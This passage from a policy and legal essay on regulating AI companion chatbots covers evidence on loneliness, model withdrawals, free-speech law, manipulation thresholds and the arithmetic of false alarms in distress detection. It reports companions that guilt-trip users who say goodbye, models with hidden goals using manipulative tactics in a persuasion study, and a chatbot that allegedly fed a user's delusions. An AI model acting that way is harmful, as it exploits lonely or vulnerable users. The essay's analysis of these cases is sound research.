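Parts of a duty of loyalty may be easier to define than a duty of care. "Take no undisclosed commission" and "do not reward staff for longer sessions" are clear instructions that a regulator can check, but a positive obligation to pursue users' best interests is vague. Legislators could adopt the prohibitions first. This would probably require a statute because, according to LPE Project's *Privacy Legislation, Not Common Law Duties*, no court had yet recognised an information fiduciary. The article presents the idea as a useful model for legislation. Daniel Solove, a privacy scholar, complains on TeachPrivacy that Khan and Pozen took the idea "far too literally". He wants lawmakers to adapt concepts from fiduciary law without adopting all of it.

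Even clear prohibitions need someone to detect breaches. A company makes a disloyal decision in a meeting or a training run, and the user sees only a companion that seems slightly more affectionate than it did last month. She is as unlikely to sue over this as over a harm she can't trace. A regulator could inspect Lange's records of design decisions if the law required companies to keep them and gave the regulator a right to see them.

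## What is lost when the law acts before harm is shown?

A regulator that limits a feature before anyone has suffered harm also limits it for the people it was helping. ITIF's *AI Companions Risk Over-Regulation with State Legislation* warns that states may hold companions back "before the technology can reach its full potential". Its examples are tutors that don't judge, a safe place to try out parts of one's personality, and someone to talk to when friends are unavailable. Much of this is prediction, but researchers have tested one of the claimed benefits, relief from loneliness.

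### Do companions relieve loneliness?

De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024), in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, randomly assigned online workers to spend 15 minutes talking to a chatbot, talking to another participant, using YouTube or doing nothing. Loneliness, on a 100-point scale, fell from 33.5 to 26.8 among people who talked to the chatbot and from 38.4 to 31.3 among those who talked to another person. It rose from 41.2 to 46.1 among those who did nothing and showed no clear change among those who used YouTube. The groups were small, with 54 people talking to the chatbot and 46 to a person, because the researchers dropped about half their recruits, mostly for failing a comprehension check. The results held when the researchers included them.

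In a second experiment, 314 people completed a week of daily 15-minute chats with a GPT-4 companion that had a memory, while 362 others only reported how lonely they felt. Each session lowered loneliness by about 6 points on average, or a fifth of a standard deviation. After their chats, users were clearly less lonely than the comparison group on four of the seven days. But the comparison group also grew less lonely over the week, and the daily drop didn't get bigger. De Freitas (2026), in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, calls the relief acute rather than durable.

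His review covers other evidence on both sides. In a six-week study, college students who used a wellness-oriented companion had better wellbeing at the end than students who didn't. In a survey, 3% of Replika users said the app had helped prevent their suicide. Such reports can't establish that it saved anyone, but they are too serious to ignore. Another trial found that texting daily with a randomly chosen human peer reduced loneliness more than texting with a chatbot, although the human pairs had met briefly beforehand.

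In the longest follow-up, by contrast, users who stayed heavily engaged reported lower wellbeing. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Less time spent with other people in person statistically explained most of the link between continued heavy use and lower wellbeing. The links were weak, and heavy use at the start did not directly predict lower wellbeing a year later. The follow-up survey measured current chatbot use, time with people and wellbeing all at once, so some users may have withdrawn from friends because they felt worse and then turned to the app.

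These results are compatible, since a companion could ease someone's loneliness for an evening but leave them no better off after a year, or slightly worse off. A ban would give up the short-term relief, which experiments support fairly well, to avoid a long-term harm that remains uncertain. A narrower rule that switched off simulated empathy might also remove much of the relief, because De Freitas and Uguralp's team found that it depended especially on users feeling heard. A rule against guilt-tripping users who say goodbye would probably leave most of the relief intact.

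### What happens when a companion changes or disappears

In February 2023, after the Italian privacy regulator's order, Replika's maker tightened its age checks and removed erotic roleplay for users everywhere. Companions that had flirted with their users now replied "let's change the subject". *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) compared 12,793 Reddit posts from before and after the change. Negative posts rose from about 23 a day to 141, and posts mentioning a refund rose from 3 to 321. The researchers read 100 posts that software had classified as sad, and 40 of them described the total loss of the companion. Reddit moderators posted links to suicide-prevention hotlines.

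There was no such surge in the same weeks of 2022, so a seasonal explanation is unlikely. But the researchers counted posts rather than people, and satisfied users had less reason to post. About seven weeks later, the company let anyone who had joined before February return to the old version.

The Italian order concerned only Italians' data, but the company chose to remove the feature worldwide. This is a general problem with early rules, because a provider may comply in the way that is cheapest for itself and hardest on its users.

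OpenAI's withdrawal of GPT-4o was a business decision, but it gives some idea of how a legal recall might affect users. The company removed the model for most users in August 2025 and brought it back within days after protests. Among 1,482 posts from the protest studied in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026), about 27% expressed attachment to the model and 13% described depending on it for work or other practical tasks. One Japanese user, quoted in *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025), wrote "I cried all morning." OpenAI retired the model from ChatGPT in February 2026 with about two weeks' notice, according to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026).

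Lai's posts came from only 381 accounts, all using a protest hashtag, so they aren't evidence of how common this grief was. They could also be used to argue either for leaving a product alone or for regulating it. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) relays a researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement. If users' grief were a sufficient reason to leave a product alone, the provider that had made its users most dependent would have the strongest protection from regulators.

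Regulators could spare existing users some of this grief by phasing a rule in or by applying it only to new users, much as Replika's maker eventually did. Either approach would leave some people with a product the regulator considers unsafe, which is easier to accept for a flirtatious character than for one that encourages delusions.

### May adults choose an attachment that others think unwise?

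A user in Lai's study compared the removal of GPT-4o to "a tyrant parent yanking the plate away". Those who want the law to hold back make the same complaint about the state, arguing that people usually understand their own interests better than officials do and that running one's own life has value even when the results are poor. The widow may consider her $9,000 of upgrades her best purchase that year, and the law wouldn't stop her from marrying a man her daughter detested.

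The usual reply is that a choice is weak evidence of what someone wants if the other side shaped that choice. In *Disconsents*, Levinson and Pozen (2026) argue that power imbalances, information gaps and predictable errors of judgement have weakened consent across American law. They still regard consent as indispensable, but think that changing the consent rules will typically fail to protect vulnerable people. This suggests that a longer consent form for companion apps wouldn't help much.

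There is some evidence that companions can lead people to act against their own wishes. Most users who replied when a companion tried to manipulate them into staying said again that they were leaving, and some people in the British trial came to want the AI more while liking it less. De Freitas suggests in his review that a user may stay out of duty, because a companion that pleads "I exist solely for you, remember?" appeals to the urge to look after someone in distress. He also suggests that older people who have lost relatives or pets may be especially susceptible. The widow fits that description, but nobody has yet tested the idea.

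The reply goes too far, however, if it treats attachment itself as proof of manipulation, because then no user's wish to keep a companion would ever count. Regulators need some separate sign that the choice isn't the user's own, such as a hidden commission or her statement that she wants to stop. A rule that stops an app from pleading when a user says goodbye enforces what she has just said. But if she wants the app to remember her husband and there is no such sign, officials would need much better evidence to overrule her than a month-long trial that found no effect on depression.

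Protective defaults that adults can change respect this distinction, though a provider may press users to switch them off. The argument from autonomy is also weaker when the harm falls on someone else. Suzanne Adams, whose son killed her after ChatGPT had allegedly fed his delusions, had not agreed to take that risk.

### How do American courts review early rules?

In the United States, an early rule can also fail because it restricts speech. Courts apply strict scrutiny to most laws that restrict speech because of its content, so the state must prove that the law serves a compelling interest by the least restrictive means. Few laws pass this test. If a law burdens speech only incidentally, courts apply intermediate scrutiny, which requires the law to serve an important interest without burdening much more speech than necessary.

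In June 2025, in Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton, the Supreme Court applied the easier test and upheld a Texas law that made pornography sites check ages. The majority reasoned that minors have no constitutional right to material that is obscene for them, so a state may demand proof of age. Georgia's chatbot law fits this reasoning closely because it requires an age check only for sexually explicit features. The GUARD Act fits it less well because it would mostly keep minors from ordinary conversation.

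Some courts have since accepted age rules for other material. In June 2026, a federal appeals court sided with Ohio on its law restricting minors' use of social media, which Techdirt, a technology blog that opposes such laws, blames partly on Paxton. In March, another appeals court ruled that the trade group NetChoice had not shown that California's requirement to estimate children's ages was likely to be unconstitutional in general, as Bloomberg Government's *NetChoice’s California Internet Law Win is Partly Reversed* (2026) reports. In *NetChoice v. Hilgers* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the District of Nebraska blocked only part of a Nebraska parental-consent law.

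Judges disagree more sharply about design. DLA Piper's *Virginia's Social Media Time‑Limit Law for Minors Blocked* (2026) describes a February ruling against daily limits on minors' use of social media, which built on the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in Moody v. NetChoice that treated a platform's selection of posts as expression. In August, a California judge refused to block a law that, by default, limits children to an hour a day of personalised feeds. According to Stanciuc's *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law* (2026), the judge thought the feeds were a "mirror" of users' own interests and not speech.

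Courts could take either view of Adam's Law, which sets a two-hour default for children. A companion that agrees with everything seems to reflect the user's own views, but its provider also writes its character, which looks more like authorship than sorting other people's posts does. Rules that ignore the content of a conversation, such as a requirement to turn off notifications, should be easier to defend than New York's ban on flattering minors, which depends on what the chatbot says.

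Mandatory notices raise a different problem, because the state is telling a company what to say. A judge found that a Colorado law requiring social-media companies to tell minors about health effects probably violates the First Amendment (Bloomberg Government, *Colorado Social Media Warnings for Minors Blocked by Court*, 2025). NetChoice sued New York over similar warnings in November 2026, and Foster (2026), in *NetChoice Sues New York*, accuses the state of making websites "act as its mouthpieces". Courts are more lenient about plain, undisputed facts, so a notice that reads "you are talking to an AI" is more likely to survive in court than a statement that companions damage health, but it may tell most users only what they already know.

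The free-speech group FIRE says the First Amendment "precludes the government from regulating chatbot speech it thinks is misleading or harmful". One New York bill it discusses would shut down certain AI companions for 24 hours after a user mentions possible self-harm. Apart from free speech concerns, the shutdown could cut someone off from a source of comfort during a crisis.

It is still unclear whether building a chatbot counts as speech. xAI, the maker of the Grok chatbot, sued Colorado over a law requiring reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination. Baker Botts' *xAI Sues to Enjoin Colorado's AI Act Before June 30 Effective Date* predicts that the case will test whether a developer's design and tuning choices are protected expression. If they are, a limit on how warm a companion chatbot can be would face a First Amendment challenge too.

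xAI also challenged Minnesota's ban on "nudification" tools, which make fake nude images of real people. A judge refused to block the ban in September 2026, but according to Techdirt's *Judge* (2026), he relied on the company's almost three-month delay in suing. The ruling is therefore a poor guide to whether a state can ban other AI features.

Liability after harm also raises free speech objections. Character.AI argued that the First Amendment barred all private injury claims against it, according to Bloomberg Law, although the judge in Garcia's case was not prepared to treat its chatbot's output as speech. If courts did treat that output as speech, a licence would face an additional obstacle, because courts are especially hostile to laws that require official permission to speak.

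### Who can bear the cost?

Dedicated companion apps are mostly small businesses. American Action Forum's *AI Companions* counts 337 apps earning revenue worldwide in 2025, 128 of them new, with expected mobile revenue of $120 million that year. That averages about $356,000 each, though a typical app probably earns less because a few popular ones take a large share. A hypothetical $50,000 audit would take 14% of the average app's revenue. The think tank also worries that different state rules will multiply these costs.

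Companies can respond by leaving. After the Supreme Court let Mississippi enforce age checks on social media while a lawsuit continued, Bluesky and Nextdoor announced they would block users in the state, according to Bloomberg Government's *NetChoice Sues Virginia Over Social-Media Age-Verification Law* (2025). Adults there lost access along with the children the law was meant to protect.

ITIF expects vague duties to have a similar effect. It criticises a North Carolina bill that would impose a duty of loyalty, because companies trying to avoid liability may make companions harder for everyone to use. This is a fair objection to an undefined duty, but lawsuits can have the same effect. Garcia's lawsuit may have led Character.AI to close open-ended chats to minors.

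### Which objections apply only to bans?

Every early rule imposes compliance costs on harmless providers as well as harmful ones. Any rule that affects a chatbot's words or design may also face a free-speech challenge. These objections are stronger when a rule is more burdensome or controls more closely what the chatbot says. They are reasons to prefer short, precise requirements, and ITIF itself calls disclosure rules and limits on game-like rewards more reasonable than bans.

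Acting before harm is shown can take away relief from loneliness, cause grief when a companion disappears and overrule adults' choices. These objections apply mainly to bans on companion apps, but also to rules that remove the feature a user values most, since someone whose companion turns cold may feel that it has gone. They have little force against a duty to let users leave, a rule against secret commissions or a pre-release test. The widow would lose the companion she talks to every day if the state shut down her app, but she would lose nothing she cares about if the app had to disclose who paid for its investment advice.

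## Which measures of asymmetry could justify earlier intervention?

A duty of loyalty arises from a user's dependence, but none of its supporters gives a figure for how much dependence is enough. A licence or a design rule needs a clearer trigger, meaning a measured quantity that brings an ex ante rule into force once it passes a set level. Contract law has long faced a similar problem with unequal bargaining power, and the results have been discouraging.

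### Contract law never found a unit

In Lloyds Bank v Bundy (1974), the English judge Lord Denning tried to make unequal bargaining power a general ground for cancelling contracts, arguing that duress, undue influence and several other defences all rested on it. The House of Lords rejected the idea in 1985. Barnhizer, in *Inequality of Bargaining Power*, thinks Denning's principle was too crude for judges to apply consistently.

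American courts still consider bargaining power, mainly when they decide whether a contract is unconscionable. Helveston and Jacobs, in *The Incoherent Role of Bargaining Power in Contract Law*, found hundreds of decisions that discuss bargaining power and none that properly defines it. Judges call a gap "vast" or "overwhelming" without saying what they are measuring. Some ask whether the weaker party could have gone elsewhere, and some ask whether she could have negotiated. Others go by her status, assuming that consumers are weak and business owners are not. As a result, a court may enforce a clause against a shopkeeper but refuse to enforce the same clause against her customer.

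More exact substitutes have the same problem. Negotiating skill comes in degrees, and rich parties can hire it. A judge who looks for one-sided results needs a fair contract to compare them with. Barnhizer adds that power changes during a relationship, so a large corporation that urgently needs a small owner's wharf may temporarily be the weaker party. The widow could choose among hundreds of apps when she signed up, but eight months later the only companion that remembered her husband was the one she had. Measuring her bargaining power at sign-up would have recorded it at its highest.

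Helveston and Jacobs contrast bargaining power with monopoly power, which competition law defines as the ability to raise prices significantly, durably and profitably above the competitive level. Lawyers can bring evidence of monopoly power because the definition specifies an effect. Helveston and Jacobs would remove bargaining power from contract law altogether. For chatbots, a less drastic lesson is that a trigger for earlier intervention should specify an effect the product has on its users, and how large that effect must be, rather than depend on how powerful the provider seems.

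### When an imbalance calls for an early rule

One test, inferred from Shavell's model, is that a measurable imbalance supports acting before harm only if it makes remedies after harm fail. This test is neither settled law nor Shavell's own proposal. Remedies fail if victims don't notice the harm, can't prove what caused it, or can't be fully compensated because money won't repair the loss or the provider can't pay. Otherwise, the imbalance supports stricter liability, such as a reversed burden of proof or liability without fault.

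If a chatbot argues a customer into an overpriced phone contract, a court can deal with the chatbot's superior skill because she sees the bill, has the transcript and can get a refund. But a man may not notice a companion AI gradually taking the place of his friends, and no court can restore the years he lost.

Proof is the hardest of the three conditions to apply, because chat logs give courts better evidence than they usually have. Liability may be enough where courts can order providers to disclose the logs, as the EU's new directive allows. Early rules are more useful when no record could establish causation, as with the effect of a warm model on any one person in the British trial.

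An imbalance can pass the test even if no available rule would reduce the harm. A rule that imposes little burden, such as letting users leave, hardly needs the test to justify it.

### Six possible measures

A useful trigger for earlier intervention has to appear before the harm, predict it, be hard for the provider to manipulate and cost little to measure. None of the obvious candidates meets all four conditions.

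| Measure | Visible before harm? | Predicts harm? | Hard to game? | Cheap? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion compared with human experts | Yes, in a trial | Weakly | No | Fairly |
| Lasting change in belief or spending | Spending yes, belief only after months | Spending better than belief | Fairly | Spending only |
| Dependence and distress on leaving | Partly, in a month-long trial | Not yet shown | Only if testers use the released version | No |
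| What the provider knows about the user | Yes, from its records | Little evidence | Fairly, with inspection | Yes |
| The user's vulnerability | Only by monitoring her | For groups, poorly for individuals | No | Costs privacy |
| Revenue that rises with reliance | Yes, from accounts | Shows a motive | Partly | Yes |

Researchers have measured persuasion better than other asymmetries, but it makes a poor trigger for earlier intervention. AI models already beat champion debaters on average, so a threshold at the level of human experts would probably catch every leading chatbot without helping regulators identify which ones to worry about. Providers could also manipulate the score. Because the models' advantage comes largely from how much they say, a provider could submit a terse version for testing and release a talkative one.

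A model that scores high for persuasion on one subject may not do so on another. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, tested the company's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants gave a view on a public policy, an investment or a food supplement. Some then chatted with the model, which had a hidden goal, and others turned over cards with one-sided arguments. Compared with the cards, the model did best on investments, less well on policy and worst on health. Indian participants' results differed from British or American ones in 22 of 24 comparisons. A regulator who tested a model only on policy questions in Britain would therefore learn little about its effect on health decisions in India.

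The investment task in Akbulut and colleagues' study is the nearest any experiment has come to the widow's $40,000. Participants split an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one, and the model argued for one of them. They then received a small real bonus, £1 in Britain, to keep or stake on the strategy they had chosen. Those who had talked to the model were more likely to stake it than those who had read the cards. But the study didn't test companionship, and participants decided soon after a single chat, with almost nothing to lose.

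They also counted manipulative tactics, such as appeals to guilt and false urgency. In the policy conversations, the model used at least one in 30.3% of its replies when told to manipulate and in 8.8% when told only to pursue its goal. Yet it was about equally effective at changing people's views on policy under both instructions. Appeals to fear or guilt were correlated with less change, though they may not have caused it. Counting tactics is therefore a poor way to predict a chatbot's influence. The counts can still support a ban on the tactics themselves, if one accepts the researchers' view that manipulation wrongs a person even when it doesn't work.

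Lasting change in attitudes is closer to real harm, but measuring it takes months, and the provider may have replaced the model by then. Most of the attitude change in the debating experiments didn't last anyway. When money is involved, it matters more whether users can undo what they did while persuaded, so their spending is a better trigger for intervention than their beliefs. The provider's billing system records spending immediately, and it is easy to add up. But a large bill doesn't prove harm, because a rich user may enjoy the app.

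Dependence best fits the test for early action. A person may not notice it or be able to trace it to the chatbot, and a court can't reverse its effects. But its link to later harm is still unproven, so it can justify a requirement that providers check for dependence early, but not a ban. Scoring each model's warmth would cost less than running a trial with users, but a rule that treated the warmest product as the most dangerous would rank products wrongly, because attachment peaked at a moderate level of warmth.

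An inspector could easily check what a provider stores about its users, but there is little evidence so far that this knowledge adds to the provider's influence. The stored records are also the evidence a court would need, so this imbalance in knowledge mainly supports stricter liability. Providers would still need a small duty in advance to keep their logs, because a provider that has deleted them can't be made to produce them. That duty would conflict with users' interest in having intimate conversations erased.

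One measure is whether a provider's revenue rises as users become more reliant, since that gives it a motive to encourage dependence. Auditors could check how much of an app's income comes from its heaviest users, or whether it offers upgrades more often after sad conversations. A provider might avoid earlier intervention by charging everyone the same monthly fee, which would be a good outcome because it would remove much of the reward for heavy use.

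### Thresholds that companies and regulators have already written

Regulators and AI companies already treat manipulation as a danger that could call for action before release, but their written thresholds contain almost no numbers. The EU's general-purpose AI code of practice is a voluntary way for makers of the most advanced models to meet their duties under the AI Act. Signatories must always assess four risks, which CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists as loss of control, cyber offence, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Companies must decide whether each risk is acceptable, and the code doesn't set the level at which it becomes unacceptable.

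METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows how hard it is to define a measurable danger level for manipulation. METR, which evaluates AI models, wrote it as a template for companies following the code. A model reaches one of the template's danger levels for cyberattacks if it solves, half the time, challenges that would take a typical human expert eight hours. For manipulation, the template leaves a blank where companies should define a measurable level. When METR updated the document between August and November 2025, it added a second level for cyberattacks but left the manipulation entry blank.

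Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines its threshold only in words, as a model able to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes settings, where severe harm could reasonably result. Google calls this threshold exploratory and says its risk assessments often involve "some level of subjective analysis". It also sets lower "alert thresholds" to warn that a model may be getting close. Google may move an alert threshold that a model has reached if it judges that the risk is acceptable and the main threshold is still distant.

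Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) applied these thresholds to a released model. In a study of 610 people, Gemini 3 Pro changed beliefs and behaviour more than printed arguments did on most measures, but not significantly more than its predecessor did. Google reported that the results "did not near alert thresholds" but did not give the thresholds' values, so outsiders can't tell how far below them the results fell.

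These thresholds concern large-scale damage, so they would also miss most companion harms. The code's definition, which METR quotes, covers manipulation that targets "large populations or high-stakes decision-makers". An app that steered lonely customers into bad purchases one at a time might never qualify, unless a regulator counted those customers together. The duties also fall on the company that makes the model, which may not be the one that runs the app.

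Part of the vagueness is unavoidable. Akbulut and colleagues point out that researchers can't ethically cause serious harm in an experiment, so they measure milder effects and treat them as a warning. Any threshold that applies before release will rely on similar substitutes.

### A trigger set on a person: the false-alarm problem

The law could instead intervene only when a particular user shows signs of trouble. Barnhizer found that courts help people who fit a stereotype of weakness and overlook others who are in fact weak. A provider that reads a user's messages could judge weakness more accurately. But most people aren't in danger at any given time, so even a good detector's warnings would mostly be false alarms.

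OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with "explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent". This is a share of users, and it includes only those who reveal such thoughts openly. Fraser and colleagues treat it as a share of interactions, so their million suicide-related conversations a week should be a million people. The Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* reports that ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, which implies about 1.2 million such users.

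OpenAI gives no error rates for its detection system. Suppose that a detector catches 90% of the people at risk (its sensitivity) and correctly clears 99% of everyone else (its specificity). In one week it would produce these results:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People at risk | 1,080,000 | 120,000 | 1,200,000 |
| Everyone else | 7,988,000 | 790,812,000 | 798,800,000 |

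Only 12% of the roughly 9.1 million flags are correct. Catching every person at risk would raise this to 13%, because the false alarms come from the much larger group who are not at risk. Cutting those false alarms by nine-tenths, to a specificity of 99.9%, would raise it from 12% to 57%. OpenAI describes the same problem and says it has to accept some false positives to detect a useful share of real cases.

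A second check with the same accuracy would make 92% of the remaining flags right if its mistakes were unrelated to those of the first, though it would miss another 108,000 people at risk. Unrelated mistakes are unlikely, since both checks would probably wrongly flag a novelist drafting a suicide scene, for example. Human reviewers would do better, but at five minutes a flag the work would take nearly 19,000 full-time staff.

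For every user it correctly identifies, the detector flags more than seven others by mistake, so a response to a flag is worthwhile only if it does more good for one person in danger than harm to seven who aren't. Showing a helpline number easily meets that standard, since it takes only a few seconds of the other seven users' time. Telephoning relatives or the police probably doesn't, unless a human has looked at the conversation first. If false flags fell at random, about four in ten users would receive at least one within a year. In practice, the same people would probably be flagged repeatedly, which is worse for them.

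Dependence would be even harder to detect. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of weekly users show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, so the same arithmetic applies. But 99% specificity is an optimistic assumption because no clear line separates fondness from dependence. Even clinicians who rated ChatGPT's replies in sensitive conversations agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

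### A trigger set on a product

A trigger set on a product relies on averages rather than labelling individual users, so the detector's errors matter much less. In the example, the detector flags 1.13% of all users. If this rose to 1.20% after an update and the detector's error rates hadn't changed, the true share of people at risk would have risen by about half. Most of the 9 million individual flags would still be wrong, but the rise would be a good reason to investigate the update.

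Absolute levels are much less reliable. If the detector wrongly flagged 1.1% of people who were not at risk but the provider assumed 1%, the provider would estimate that 0.26% of users were at risk instead of 0.15%. OpenAI warns that even small differences in measurement can significantly change its figures. If a law required action above a fixed level, whether a provider had to act would therefore depend partly on the detector's accuracy. A comparison of two versions of a chatbot, with users assigned at random, would be a sounder trigger.

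A trial is better for effects that are common but hard for users to notice. Suppose a fifth of people come to want an emotionally cool chatbot more while liking it less, and a warmer version adds one case for every 23 users, the rate in the British trial. A month-long trial with about 1,500 people on each version would detect the difference four times out of five. By the usual statistical standard, it would wrongly find a difference between two equally safe versions one time in 20. That mistake would lead to a second trial at one company, whereas a detector that watches individuals makes 8 million mistakes a week.

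Trials of this size can't detect rare harms. If 3,000 participants resembled ChatGPT's users, only four or five would show explicit signs of suicidal intent in a given week. Averages can also hide a small group whom the product harms badly, and a product trigger doesn't help a user who is in crisis now. For suicide, providers therefore need to monitor individual conversations despite the false alarms, and respond gently enough that those alarms do little damage.

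### Matching the response to the trigger

The less certain a trigger is, the lighter and more reversible the response should be. The pairings below are suggestions, not existing law.

| Trigger | What it establishes | Proportionate response |
|---|---|---|
| A user's messages suggest suicidal distress | Little about any one user, since most flags are false | Show a helpline and change the tone; a person checks before anyone calls the family |
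| A user's monthly spending passes a set amount | The amount, but not whether it does harm | Pause purchases for a day and ask her to confirm outside the chat |
| An audit finds that the app pleads with users who say goodbye | The conduct itself | An order to stop, then fines |
| A trial finds that the released version increases dependence | An average effect whose long-term harm is uncertain | A cooler default that adults can change, and a longer study at the provider's expense |
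| Income rises with heavy use or low mood | A motive | An audit of how the app times its offers |
| Long-term studies link the product to serious illness | Harm, on average | Suspension or recall |

A spending trigger of $500 a month would have stopped the widow after about two weeks at her average rate of spending. It would delay a wealthy customer who enjoys the app by a day. Customers would have to confirm further spending outside the chat, because otherwise the companion could argue for the purchase. The widow's $40,000 went to the provider's business partner and might never have appeared in the app's billing records, so a rule for that payment would need a product trigger, such as the app recommending any investment.

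Triggers also give providers a reason not to measure. If a flag creates a duty to act, a provider can save money by using a detector that rarely flags anyone, and can adjust it without disclosing the change. The law would therefore need to require measurement regardless of the results and let outsiders check it. A regulator could send the detector simulated conversations, some with signs of distress and some without, and count how many it classified correctly. This would produce the error rates missing from OpenAI's figures without anyone reading real users' messages.
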